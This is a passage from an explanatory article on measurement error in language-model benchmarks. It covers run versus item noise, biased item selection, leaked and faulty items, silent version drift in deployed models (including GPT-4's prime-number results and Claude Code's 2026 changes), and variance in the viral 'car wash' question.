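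Item noise can exceed run noise at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise made up most of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise made up most of it at 0.2, although the total stayed about the same. A paired analysis can still leave a ranking unresolved. In the LeetCode study, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking remained statistically indistinguishable after a paired analysis with five runs per problem.

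This is why some researchers recommend more items and others recommend more runs. To measure one model's level, a tester mainly needs more items, because the full item component stays in the error. To compare two models on the same items, more runs can be nearly as useful. The next table assumes variance components of 0.125 for runs and 0.125 for items, of which 0.02 is specific to the model. These values are consistent with the HumanEval figures.

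| Change to a test with one run per item | Cut in the error variance of one model's score | Cut in the error variance of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many runs | 25% | 43% |
| Ten times as many runs | 45% | 78% |
| Unlimited runs | 50% | 86% |
| Twice as many items | 50% | 50% |

New items are still better than reruns for both purposes if they cost the same, since each new item also brings a new run. They seldom cost the same, because somebody has to write and check them. (A later section deals with the costs.)

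When nobody has measured the variance components, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference with one run per item is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models that score about 80% on 89 tasks, that is √(0.16/89), or 4.2 percentage points, so a gap smaller than about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

Pairing on items does not remove effects that depend on the wording or the grader. If a prompt suits model A better than model B, A benefits on every item, and adding items only makes the unfair result look more certain. Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that when a language model grades a test and favors one system, only more graders can reduce the error.

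Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a difference. Wang gives the example of one model that answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough runs, a tester could be sure that the second model is better on those questions, but the difference might not matter. If the tester took a majority vote on each question over many runs, both models would score 100%.

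### Items that are not a random sample

The standard errors for generalized accuracy assume that the items represent the population the claim is about. If they do not, the score may be biased, meaning that it has an error in one direction that does not shrink as the test gets longer. The standard error does not include this bias, so a long test with badly chosen items can have a small standard error and still give an inaccurate score.

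#### Items chosen because a model failed

Selecting only the items a model failed biases its score downward. Suppose a model passes 70% of runs on a large set of items, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and half of that comes from runs (σ²ᵣ = 0.105). If a tester runs every item once and keeps only the failures, the model's score on those items is zero. If the tester then runs them again, the expected score is σ²ᵣ divided by the failure rate, or 0.105/0.3 = 35%.

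The rise from 0% to 35% is regression to the mean, because some of the first failures were bad luck. Fresh runs correct for this. The gap between 35% and 70% exists because the remaining items are harder than average, and more reruns will not close it.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) selected problems of middling difficulty based on eight runs each, then measured them with 128 new runs. The average solve rate was 0.522 in the first runs and 0.552 in the new ones. The second figure is free of the luck that affected the selection, but it describes only the selected problems.

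*Humanity's Last Exam* is a well-known benchmark of 2,500 expert questions. To build it, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores at launch were "partially by design". Models still answered a few questions correctly on the retest, and Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise between runs.

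Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, measured how much this kind of selection changes scores. They had a language model draft questions about everyday life in Taiwan and filtered out the faulty ones, which left 2,665. They then kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, a model outside the seven, scored 72% on the full set and 59% on the questions kept, so it must have answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly. The 59% is accurate for the questions kept, but it understates how well the model would do on questions like those in the full set.

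The selection mostly preserved the ranking. When Huang and colleagues left models out of the selection one at a time, the models' order on the remaining questions matched their order on the full set, except that two models less than a point apart on both swapped places. However, models score slightly lower when their own failures help choose the items. One of the seven, gemma-4-31B, scored 61.3% on the 1,633 questions that at least one of the other six failed. Adding the 63 questions that only gemma-4-31B failed lowered its score to 59.0%.

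The penalty could be larger when the selection is based on fewer models' scores. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, grouped into simulated workplaces, and kept the workplaces where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average scores. A new model might outscore these three partly because its own failures weren't used to choose the workplaces. Paired comparison cannot correct for this because the selection affects the models differently.

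Removing easy items has a similar effect. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks in version 4.0, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Such tasks cannot help rank those models, but removing them lowers every average that was already below 100%. The maintainers require new runs whenever the set of tasks changes, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

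A benchmark can have the wrong mix of items even if nobody selected them based on their results. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a case where two models nearly tie on a set of mostly easy questions but differ clearly on the harder ones that matter to the user.

#### Faulty items

Items with errors usually bias the score downward, because a model can fail them even if it has the skill. Terminal-Bench (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In one, the instructions specified a query in one database language, but the tests required another. Some tasks did not allow enough time or memory for a valid solution to finish.

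Version 2.1 corrected these tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958. However, the corrections reversed at least one comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the Terminus 2 harness (62.9%) than in Claude Code (58.0%) on version 2.0, but higher in Claude Code (70.1%) than in Terminus 2 (63.8%) on version 2.1.

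#### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates mainly increase the variance. A model that passes one version of a question will probably pass the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new question. If items come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the error variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the usual formula gives. With 100 items in 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 4.2, so the test is only as precise as one with about 24 unrelated items.

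Duplicates are common in large collections. Huang and colleagues extracted 629,343 items from 15 years of Taiwan's national examinations and removed 265,736 of them as reprints. Looser relationships between items, such as a shared subject, may matter much less. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that grouping questions into 57 subjects raised a top-ranked model's standard error only from 0.00402 to 0.00414.

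Duplicates can also cause bias if they give too much weight to an unusually easy or hard topic. Removing them solves both problems. If the groups are intentional, as when a tester writes several questions about each document, the tester can treat the group as the unit of sampling when calculating the standard error.

#### Items seen in training

If a model saw the test questions and answers during training, its score is biased upward as an estimate of how it would do on new questions. Suppose it would pass 60% of new items but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score about 0.8 × 60% + 20%, or 68%. More runs will only narrow the interval around 68%, and so will more items if the same proportion of them has leaked. Because the model passes the memorized items every time, its results will also vary less between runs than they would on new items.

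The size of the bias depends on how many items leaked and how well the model would have done on those items without the leak. Huang and colleagues found that 136 of the 20,160 test questions in TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, also appeared word for word in the parts of the dataset meant for training and practice. That overlap could raise a score by at most 0.7 points, but this limit doesn't cover leaks from elsewhere, such as web pages that reprint the test.

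Keeping questions hidden is the most direct protection against leaks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST program, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. Maintainers of public benchmarks can remove compromised items only after someone notices them, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers did with two tasks whose solutions had appeared online. Pairing two models on the same items removes the bias from their comparison only if the leak raised both scores equally, and outsiders seldom know enough about the training data to check.

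## Changes in the model between tests

Companies keep changing the systems behind their product names, so two people who test "the same model" a month apart may have tested different systems. Such change is called version drift, and it can affect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings or the surrounding software. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that many changes affect the software but not the weights.

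The table gives an example of each main kind of change. The DeepSeek example comes from Abraham and Bucknall, and the numerical precision example comes from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026). The rest come from two accounts by the AI company Anthropic of its own faults, *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

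| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | The name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months |
| Numerical precision | A Llama model with 4-bit weights scored 1.7 points lower than the 16-bit original |
| Default reasoning effort | Anthropic lowered it from high to medium in its coding agent, Claude Code |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | A new line limited the length of Claude Code's messages |
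| Memory handling | Claude Code began to discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| Routing (which server handles a request) | Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs |

A routing fault can give two users different systems at the same time. The one in the table began on August 5, 2025, and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers then made it worse, and InfoQ (2025) reports that 16% of requests were affected in the worst hour, on August 31. If every misrouted request had failed, an 80% pass rate would have dropped by 0.6 points at first and by about 13 points at the peak. Two other faults overlapped with this one, and users' reports contradicted one another. In *Anthropic*, a note on the episode, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations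 missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### Why drift is not a random facet

Model versions cannot be a random facet because they are not a sample from a larger set. Each version results from a particular sequence of decisions and mistakes, so a three-point fall after one update is little help in predicting the effect of the next. An average over versions describes a system that nobody can use. Two versions also provide only one difference, which is too little to estimate a variance component. It is safer to treat the version as fixed and report a separate, dated score for each.

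Routing at a given moment is a partial exception, because if chance decides which server handles a request, the resulting variation is part of the run variance.

A difference between a model's scores on two dates can also come from changes in the items, wording, harness or grader, or from chance variation between runs. On April 12, 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports a reply from Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, who said the first result covered six tasks and the second covered 30. Calcraft said the score on the six tasks common to both had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop seemed to come from a single made-up answer in a test without repeats.

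People who compare a model with their memory of it have even less control over what differs. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes the theory that users get used to what once impressed them and begin to notice flaws. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* covers a wave of complaints that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had declined, at a time when Anthropic said it had changed neither the model nor the software that serves it. Such complaints are a good reason to run a test but weak evidence of what it will find.

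### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, an older model, on 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

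OpenAI still offered both versions, so the researchers could ask each the same questions, and the difference between the versions was real. The problem was the choice of items. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

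On a test made up only of primes, a program that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores zero, although neither can recognize a prime. Chen and colleagues' revised paper added 500 composite numbers, drawn evenly from the range 1,000 to 20,000. On the new set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Primes and composites each make up half of this set, so the figures for composites can be calculated from the other two rows of the table.

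| Items | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites (implied) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A tester who happened to test only composite numbers would have reported that GPT-4 had improved from 70% to almost 100%. Most of the change was an interaction between the model version and the kind of item. A test set with only one kind of item makes such an interaction look like a general gain or loss.

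A model could score about 84%, the March version's revised figure, by checking only the last digit of each number. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and two-thirds of the composites right. The March version's score is well above the 50% that guessing would give, but it may not reflect an ability that the June version lacked. The match does not prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test excluded every number with a factor below 30, so the shortcut could not identify any of the composites, and the March version did badly on them.

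The two teams also read the model's written reasoning differently. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and found mostly sound logic and seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the model would list the possible divisors and then assert that none worked, without doing the divisions.

GPT-4's response to the instruction to think step by step clearly changed. In March the instruction raised its accuracy on the 1,000 numbers from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it made almost no difference (51.0% and 51.1%), and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The same thing happened on a second task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) With the instruction, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from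 27.0% to 32.0%. This is better evidence of a real loss for users than the prime number results, because the answer is a count, so a switch from "yes" to "no" cannot explain the fall.

Narayanan and Kapoor say such changes affect a model's behavior, not its capability. Companies regularly fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, which can change how it responds to a prompt without removing its abilities. On the "at least once" reading of "can", the results do not show whether GPT-4 lost or kept the ability, because another prompt might have brought the reasoning back, but neither team reported one that did. On the "usually" reading, performance fell for people who relied on that instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can break products built on a model.

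The original paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the submission invalid. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, made the most detailed complaint. She analyzed logs of 6,852 sessions and argued that Claude Code's reasoning had become shallower since February. In late April, Anthropic traced the reports to three changes in its products.

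| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted in sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt limits on message length | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in an on-screen message, and most kept the new default.

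The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff did not catch it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

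The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep messages between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

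The company had begun looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

The choice of test conditions may explain part of the delay. An evaluation that starts every task in a fresh session cannot trigger a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated spending more time in them than in new ones.

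These findings do not confirm every earlier complaint. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told her that one February update had only hidden the model's reasoning, so logs could contain less of it even if the model reasoned as much as before. He also pointed to a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think. BridgeMind's post appeared on April 12, when none of the three changes was in force, according to Anthropic's dates. The company says that its API, the interface through which other software reaches the models, was unaffected throughout. Outsiders cannot check that, and Anthropic has an interest in denying that it downgraded its models on purpose.

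### How many items a small fall requires

Anthropic's account doesn't give the size of the evaluation that showed the 3% drop, or the score before it. Suppose that a pass rate really fell from 80% to 77%. A tester who gives each version its own random items, with one run per item, and wants an 80% chance of a significant result needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23)/0.03² ≈ 2,900

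items per version. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With 500 items per version, the chance of detecting the fall is only about one in five. A clean result on a few hundred tasks is therefore weak evidence that an update did no harm.

Pairing the two versions on the same items reduces the number. The variance of the difference then depends on the flip rate f, the share of items on which one version passes and the other fails. The required number of items becomes

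n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − 0.03²)/0.03²

| Flip rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 34% (results unrelated, as with separate items) | 2,900 |
| 16% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used about 25,000 questions, at temperature zero, to measure how often a model's results flip between correct and incorrect. Rerunning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or moving it to different chips or serving software, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results. Compressing its weights to 4 bits flipped 12.6%. At a flip rate of 10%, testing both versions of a model on the same questions takes about 70% fewer questions than testing each on a separate set.

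The saving is smaller when answers vary a lot between runs. If half the variance at an 80% pass rate comes from differences between runs, even two identical versions will disagree on 16% of items, and a paired test needs about 1,400 items. Several runs per item would lower that number.

A tester can also shorten the test by leaving out items that never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness and got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions accounted for 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by one altered version of the model. The shortened set is good for detecting a decline, but it no longer gives a fair estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

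Running a broad set of evaluations creates a different risk, that of a false alarm. If a tester runs 20 of them and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. Anthropic's 3% drop is more convincing than that figure suggests, because it appeared in two models and the engineers had removed individual lines to isolate their effects. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling the flips from all the evaluations, which is the best way to detect a general decline. With pooling, they could detect a fall as small as 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. To find a decline confined to one evaluation, they compare the largest observed drop with the largest that chance would produce in simulations.

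### Detecting changes from outside

Running thousands of questions every day is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes in a system. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x" and request a one-token reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little even between identical requests, so a single comparison is not enough to detect a change.

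The method collects several replies in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged over all tokens. To test whether this statistic is larger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffle the replies between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the original.

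In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 to ask 100 multiple-choice algebra questions each time.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when the difference between one day and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed the changes. Two of the companies the researchers asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of these said it regularly made changes.

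Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints in the earlier study returned. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature zero, so that the reply alternates between them. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. In 23 days they found eight changes across 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed that in one of them the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

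Neither method shows whether a change did harm. In the Amazon study, compressing one Llama model flipped 8.7% of its results with no detectable loss of accuracy. Monitoring an API also cannot detect a change in a product built on it, so it would have missed all three changes to Claude Code.

### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it affects users and the developer does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. They examined the public documents of nine AI developers. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but only five documented a name that would always refer to the same version. Two published a list showing which version each general name, or alias, currently referred to. None of the seven that had both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

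Safety evaluations have the same gap. Seven of the nine developers published numerical results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they can access is the one the company tested. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 report describes "gpt-5-thinking" without linking it to a dated API version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then audited the supporting evidence.

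Better records are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the files are identical. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to components such as system prompts and routing, update their documents when behavior on a fixed set of prompts shifts, and repeat the full evaluation when capabilities change substantially. Such a log would have included Claude Code's new effort setting, its new system prompt and the intended memory change, but not the bug, which nobody at the company knew about.

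### A design that isolates drift

To isolate drift, a tester changes the version and holds everything else constant. The tester requests fixed versions instead of aliases, uses the same harness, system prompt, effort setting and temperature, and gives both versions the same items in the same wordings. Requests to the two versions should be mixed in random order over the same hours, so that heavy traffic or a fault in the test software affects both equally. This also keeps the date the same for both versions, which matters because some prompt templates insert it. One grader should then mark all the answers together, in shuffled order and without knowing which version wrote them. If the grader is a model, marking the old answers in March and the new ones in June would add any drift in the grader to the result.

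A test should vary its items and wordings enough to reveal interactions. In the GPT-4 dispute, a test that included primes and hard composites, each with and without the instruction to reason, would have shown both the switch in the default answer and the loss of step-by-step reasoning.

Testing each model version with each harness version shows which of the two caused a change in results. If an old and a new release of a coding agent give different results with the same model, the cause is in the agent's software, and engineers can undo its changes one at a time to find it.

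Interleaving is impossible once a company has withdrawn the old version, and chatbot users usually cannot choose a version. The tester then needs a baseline from before the change, with the original answers saved so that one grader can mark both sets. It also helps to test a control on both dates, such as an open-weight model whose files and software the tester keeps unchanged. If the service falls from 80% to 73% while the control falls from 70% to 66%, something in the test has probably shifted, and only about three of the seven points are likely to come from the service. Subtracting the control's change also adds its noise, so if both changes are equally uncertain, the corrected figure has a standard error about 1.4 times that of the uncorrected one.

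## Taking a public disagreement apart

When two people test a model once each and report opposite results, the variance components show how likely that was and how much each source contributed. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and call the two results Y₁ and Y₂. The squared difference (Y₁ − Y₂)² is 1 when the testers disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average over many such pairs is the probability of disagreement. Each result is the overall pass rate plus a deviation from it. If both testers draw independently from the same universe, the pass rates cancel and the product of the two deviations averages zero, which leaves one variance for each tester:

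P(disagree) = average of (Y₁ − Y₂)² = 2Var(Y)

For an overall pass rate p this equals 2p(1 − p). Because the variance is a sum of components, the probability of disagreement is a sum too:

P(disagree) = 2σ²ᵢ + 2σ²ₚ + 2σ²ᵢₚ + 2σ²ᵣ

Anything the testers share affects both results equally, so it cancels out of the difference. The item term cancels if they use the same item, the prompt term cancels if they use the same wording, and the interaction between item and prompt cancels only if they share both.

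The invented table of four items and three prompts can serve as an example if its 12 combinations are the whole universe. The components are then 0.075 for items, 0.010 for prompts, 0.005 for the interaction and 0.160 for runs. (The earlier estimates were larger because they allowed for items and prompts outside the table.)

| What the testers share | Sources that remain | Chance of disagreement |
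|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Items, prompts, interaction, runs | 50% |
| Wording | Items, interaction, runs | 48% |
| Item | Prompts, interaction, runs | 35% |
| Item and wording | Runs | 32% |

Agreeing on the exact question would prevent only about a third of the disagreements in this example, because most of them come from chance.

The formula also has a ceiling. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, people who draw from the same universe cannot be expected to disagree more than half the time. If two groups contradict each other more often than that, they are probably drawing from different universes. When their pass rates are p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

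P(disagree) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) + (p₁ − p₂)²

The last term is a difference between what the two groups are testing, so it stays the same however many tests they run.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots "I want to wash my car," added that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread widely. IBM Think's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes skeptics who took the answers as proof that AI is not intelligent and defenders who blamed the question for leaving out information.

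The largest test of the question came from Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through a single gateway. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that Opper gave 53 models the question with no system prompt and made them choose between "drive" and "walk". When each model was run once, 11 chose to drive. When each was run ten more times, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. GPT-5, which had passed the single run, was right in seven of the ten. The write-up recommends giving models more context, which Opper sells tools for, but it lists every model's score, so readers can analyze the results themselves.

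The pass rate over the 530 repeat runs was 20%. If two people each picked one of the 53 models at random and asked it once, they would disagree 32% of the time. Differences between models account for about 22 of those 32 percentage points, and chance accounts for the other 10. So when people disagree about whether "AI" can answer the question, it is mostly because they used different models. But if GPT-5's true pass rate is 70%, two people who each asked GPT-5 once would disagree 42% of the time.

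A single run per model gave a fair estimate of the overall pass rate but not of individual models' pass rates. At a 20% pass rate, one run per model should produce about 10.6 right answers, and it produced 11. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, passed the single run and then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed the single run and then passed six of ten. Sonar also gave a poor reason for its one right answer, arguing that walking pollutes more than driving because the walker has to eat.

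Even ten runs leave a model's pass rate uncertain. The rate may be as high as 31% for a model that fails all ten and as low as 69% for one that passes all ten. Wunderlich makes the stronger claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the right answer in every run when a separate study changed the prompt.

To address the objection that people would fail too, Opper had the polling company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Each person answered once, so the poll cannot distinguish people who would always say "walk" from people who answered carelessly.

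### Six prompts for one model

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, changed the distance in the question to 100 meters and asked it of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six prompts, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Some prompts told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, a framework called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. Others included a user profile stating that the user was at home and that the car was parked in the driveway.

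| Prompt | Adds facts about the car | Adds reasoning steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | No | No | 0% |
| Role of expert adviser | No | No | 0% |
| Role and profile | Yes | No | 30% |
| Role and STAR | No | Yes | 85% |
| Role, STAR and profile | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| All of these, plus background on a recent road trip | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The average pass rate is 52%, so two testers who each drew one of these prompts at random and ran it once would disagree 50% of the time. The variance within each prompt, p(1 − p), averages 0.064, and the variance between the six pass rates is 0.186. The prompt therefore accounts for 74% of the disagreement and the run for 26%. The usual correction for small samples raises the prompt's share only to 76%.

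That share depends heavily on which prompts count as versions of the same question. The next table repeats the calculation for subsets of the six prompts.

| Prompts admitted | Average pass rate | Chance of disagreement | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 52% | 50% | 74% |
| The three without STAR | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| The three with STAR | 93% | 12% | 6% |
| Question alone and role only | 0% | 0% | None to divide |

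Only the last row qualifies under Messing and Kishore's rules, which require variants to leave the task and the level of reasoning unchanged. The profile supplies the fact that the defenders said was missing. STAR adds no facts, but it makes the model state the goal before it answers, and Jo found that runs succeeded or failed at this step. With the role and STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

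The 74% therefore measures how much hints help, not how sensitive Sonnet 4.5 is to small changes of wording. A skeptic who always asks the plain question and a defender who always adds STAR would disagree 85% of the time, well above the ceiling for people who sample from the same universe. Of those 85 points, 72 come from the gap between the two pass rates (0.85²) and 13 from chance in the defender's runs. Both people could be right about their own prompts. Sonnet 4.5 can answer the question in the "at least once" sense, but whether it can in the "usually" sense depends on which prompts the claim covers.

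In another study, plain rewording of the question made little difference to the models' answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, gave seven open-weight models six phrasings of the car wash question and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "walk" and "drive". No model's favored answer changed with the phrasing. Six models favored walking, and GPT-OSS-120B favored driving. In Opper's test, though, GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive in only one run out of ten. Opper used a shorter distance and asked for written reasoning, while Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly without letting the model write anything. The test method may therefore matter more here than the phrasing.

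Chance can easily look like an effect of wording. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* reports that ChatGPT answered the question incorrectly at first, then correctly once the reporter wrote "I want to get my car washed", which the article presents as a clearer prompt. A model with a 50% pass rate on both wordings, run once on each, would fail the first and pass the second a quarter of the time.

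Grading can also create disagreement. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed an answer as ambiguous if it discussed both. It gave every prompt a pass rate of 0%. Jo replaced it with one that looked for recommendations, such as "should drive", and the differences in the table appeared.

#### The same steps inside a longer prompt

Jo had begun the study because InterviewMate, an interview coaching program whose prompt included STAR, once gave the right answer. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test STAR both in the original ten-line prompt and inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines. With the short prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs and in all 100 additional runs. With the long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile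 and in 6 of 20 with another.

Jo's explanation is that the long prompt also tells the model to "lead with specifics", which makes it answer before it reasons. In one manual test the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and then said that the user had to drive the car there. The experiment did not test that instruction separately from the rest of the long prompt, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it. It does show that the benefit of a hint can depend on the text around it, so two people who both told Sonnet 4.6 to use STAR could consistently get different results.

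The follow-up did not include the plain question, so it cannot show whether Sonnet 4.6 was better at answering without help. With the short STAR prompt, the score rose from 17 out of 20 on the older model to 100 out of 100, a larger rise than chance would normally produce.

### Other questions and newer models

All of these results concern one item, and more runs can't make up for that. Sonnet 4.5 failed the plain question in all 30 of its repeat runs in the Opper and Jo tests, which is good evidence about that question but very weak evidence about the model's common sense in general. The item became famous because the chatbots' answers were so surprising, so it wasn't a random choice either.

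Li and colleagues varied the item. They wrote 100 everyday choices in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In one, someone has to move a couch a short distance and cannot carry it on foot. They paired each choice with a nearly identical version that removed the requirement, for example by changing "couch" to "lamp". Human raters had to agree on the right answer to both versions before the researchers tested any model. In July 2026 they ran ten models seven times on each version. The table shows five of the models.

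| | Right answers, requirement present (100 items) | Right answers, car-wash type (16 of the 100) | Wrong answers, requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | Not reported | 10% |

Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 94% of the items with a hidden requirement, although it had never passed the plain car wash question. The format may explain some of the gap, since Li and colleagues offered two labeled options and Jo let the model answer freely. But Opper also forced a choice, and Sonnet 4.5 still failed every time. The car wash question belongs to the hardest type, in which an object has to be at the destination, and it was unusually hard for this model even within that type.

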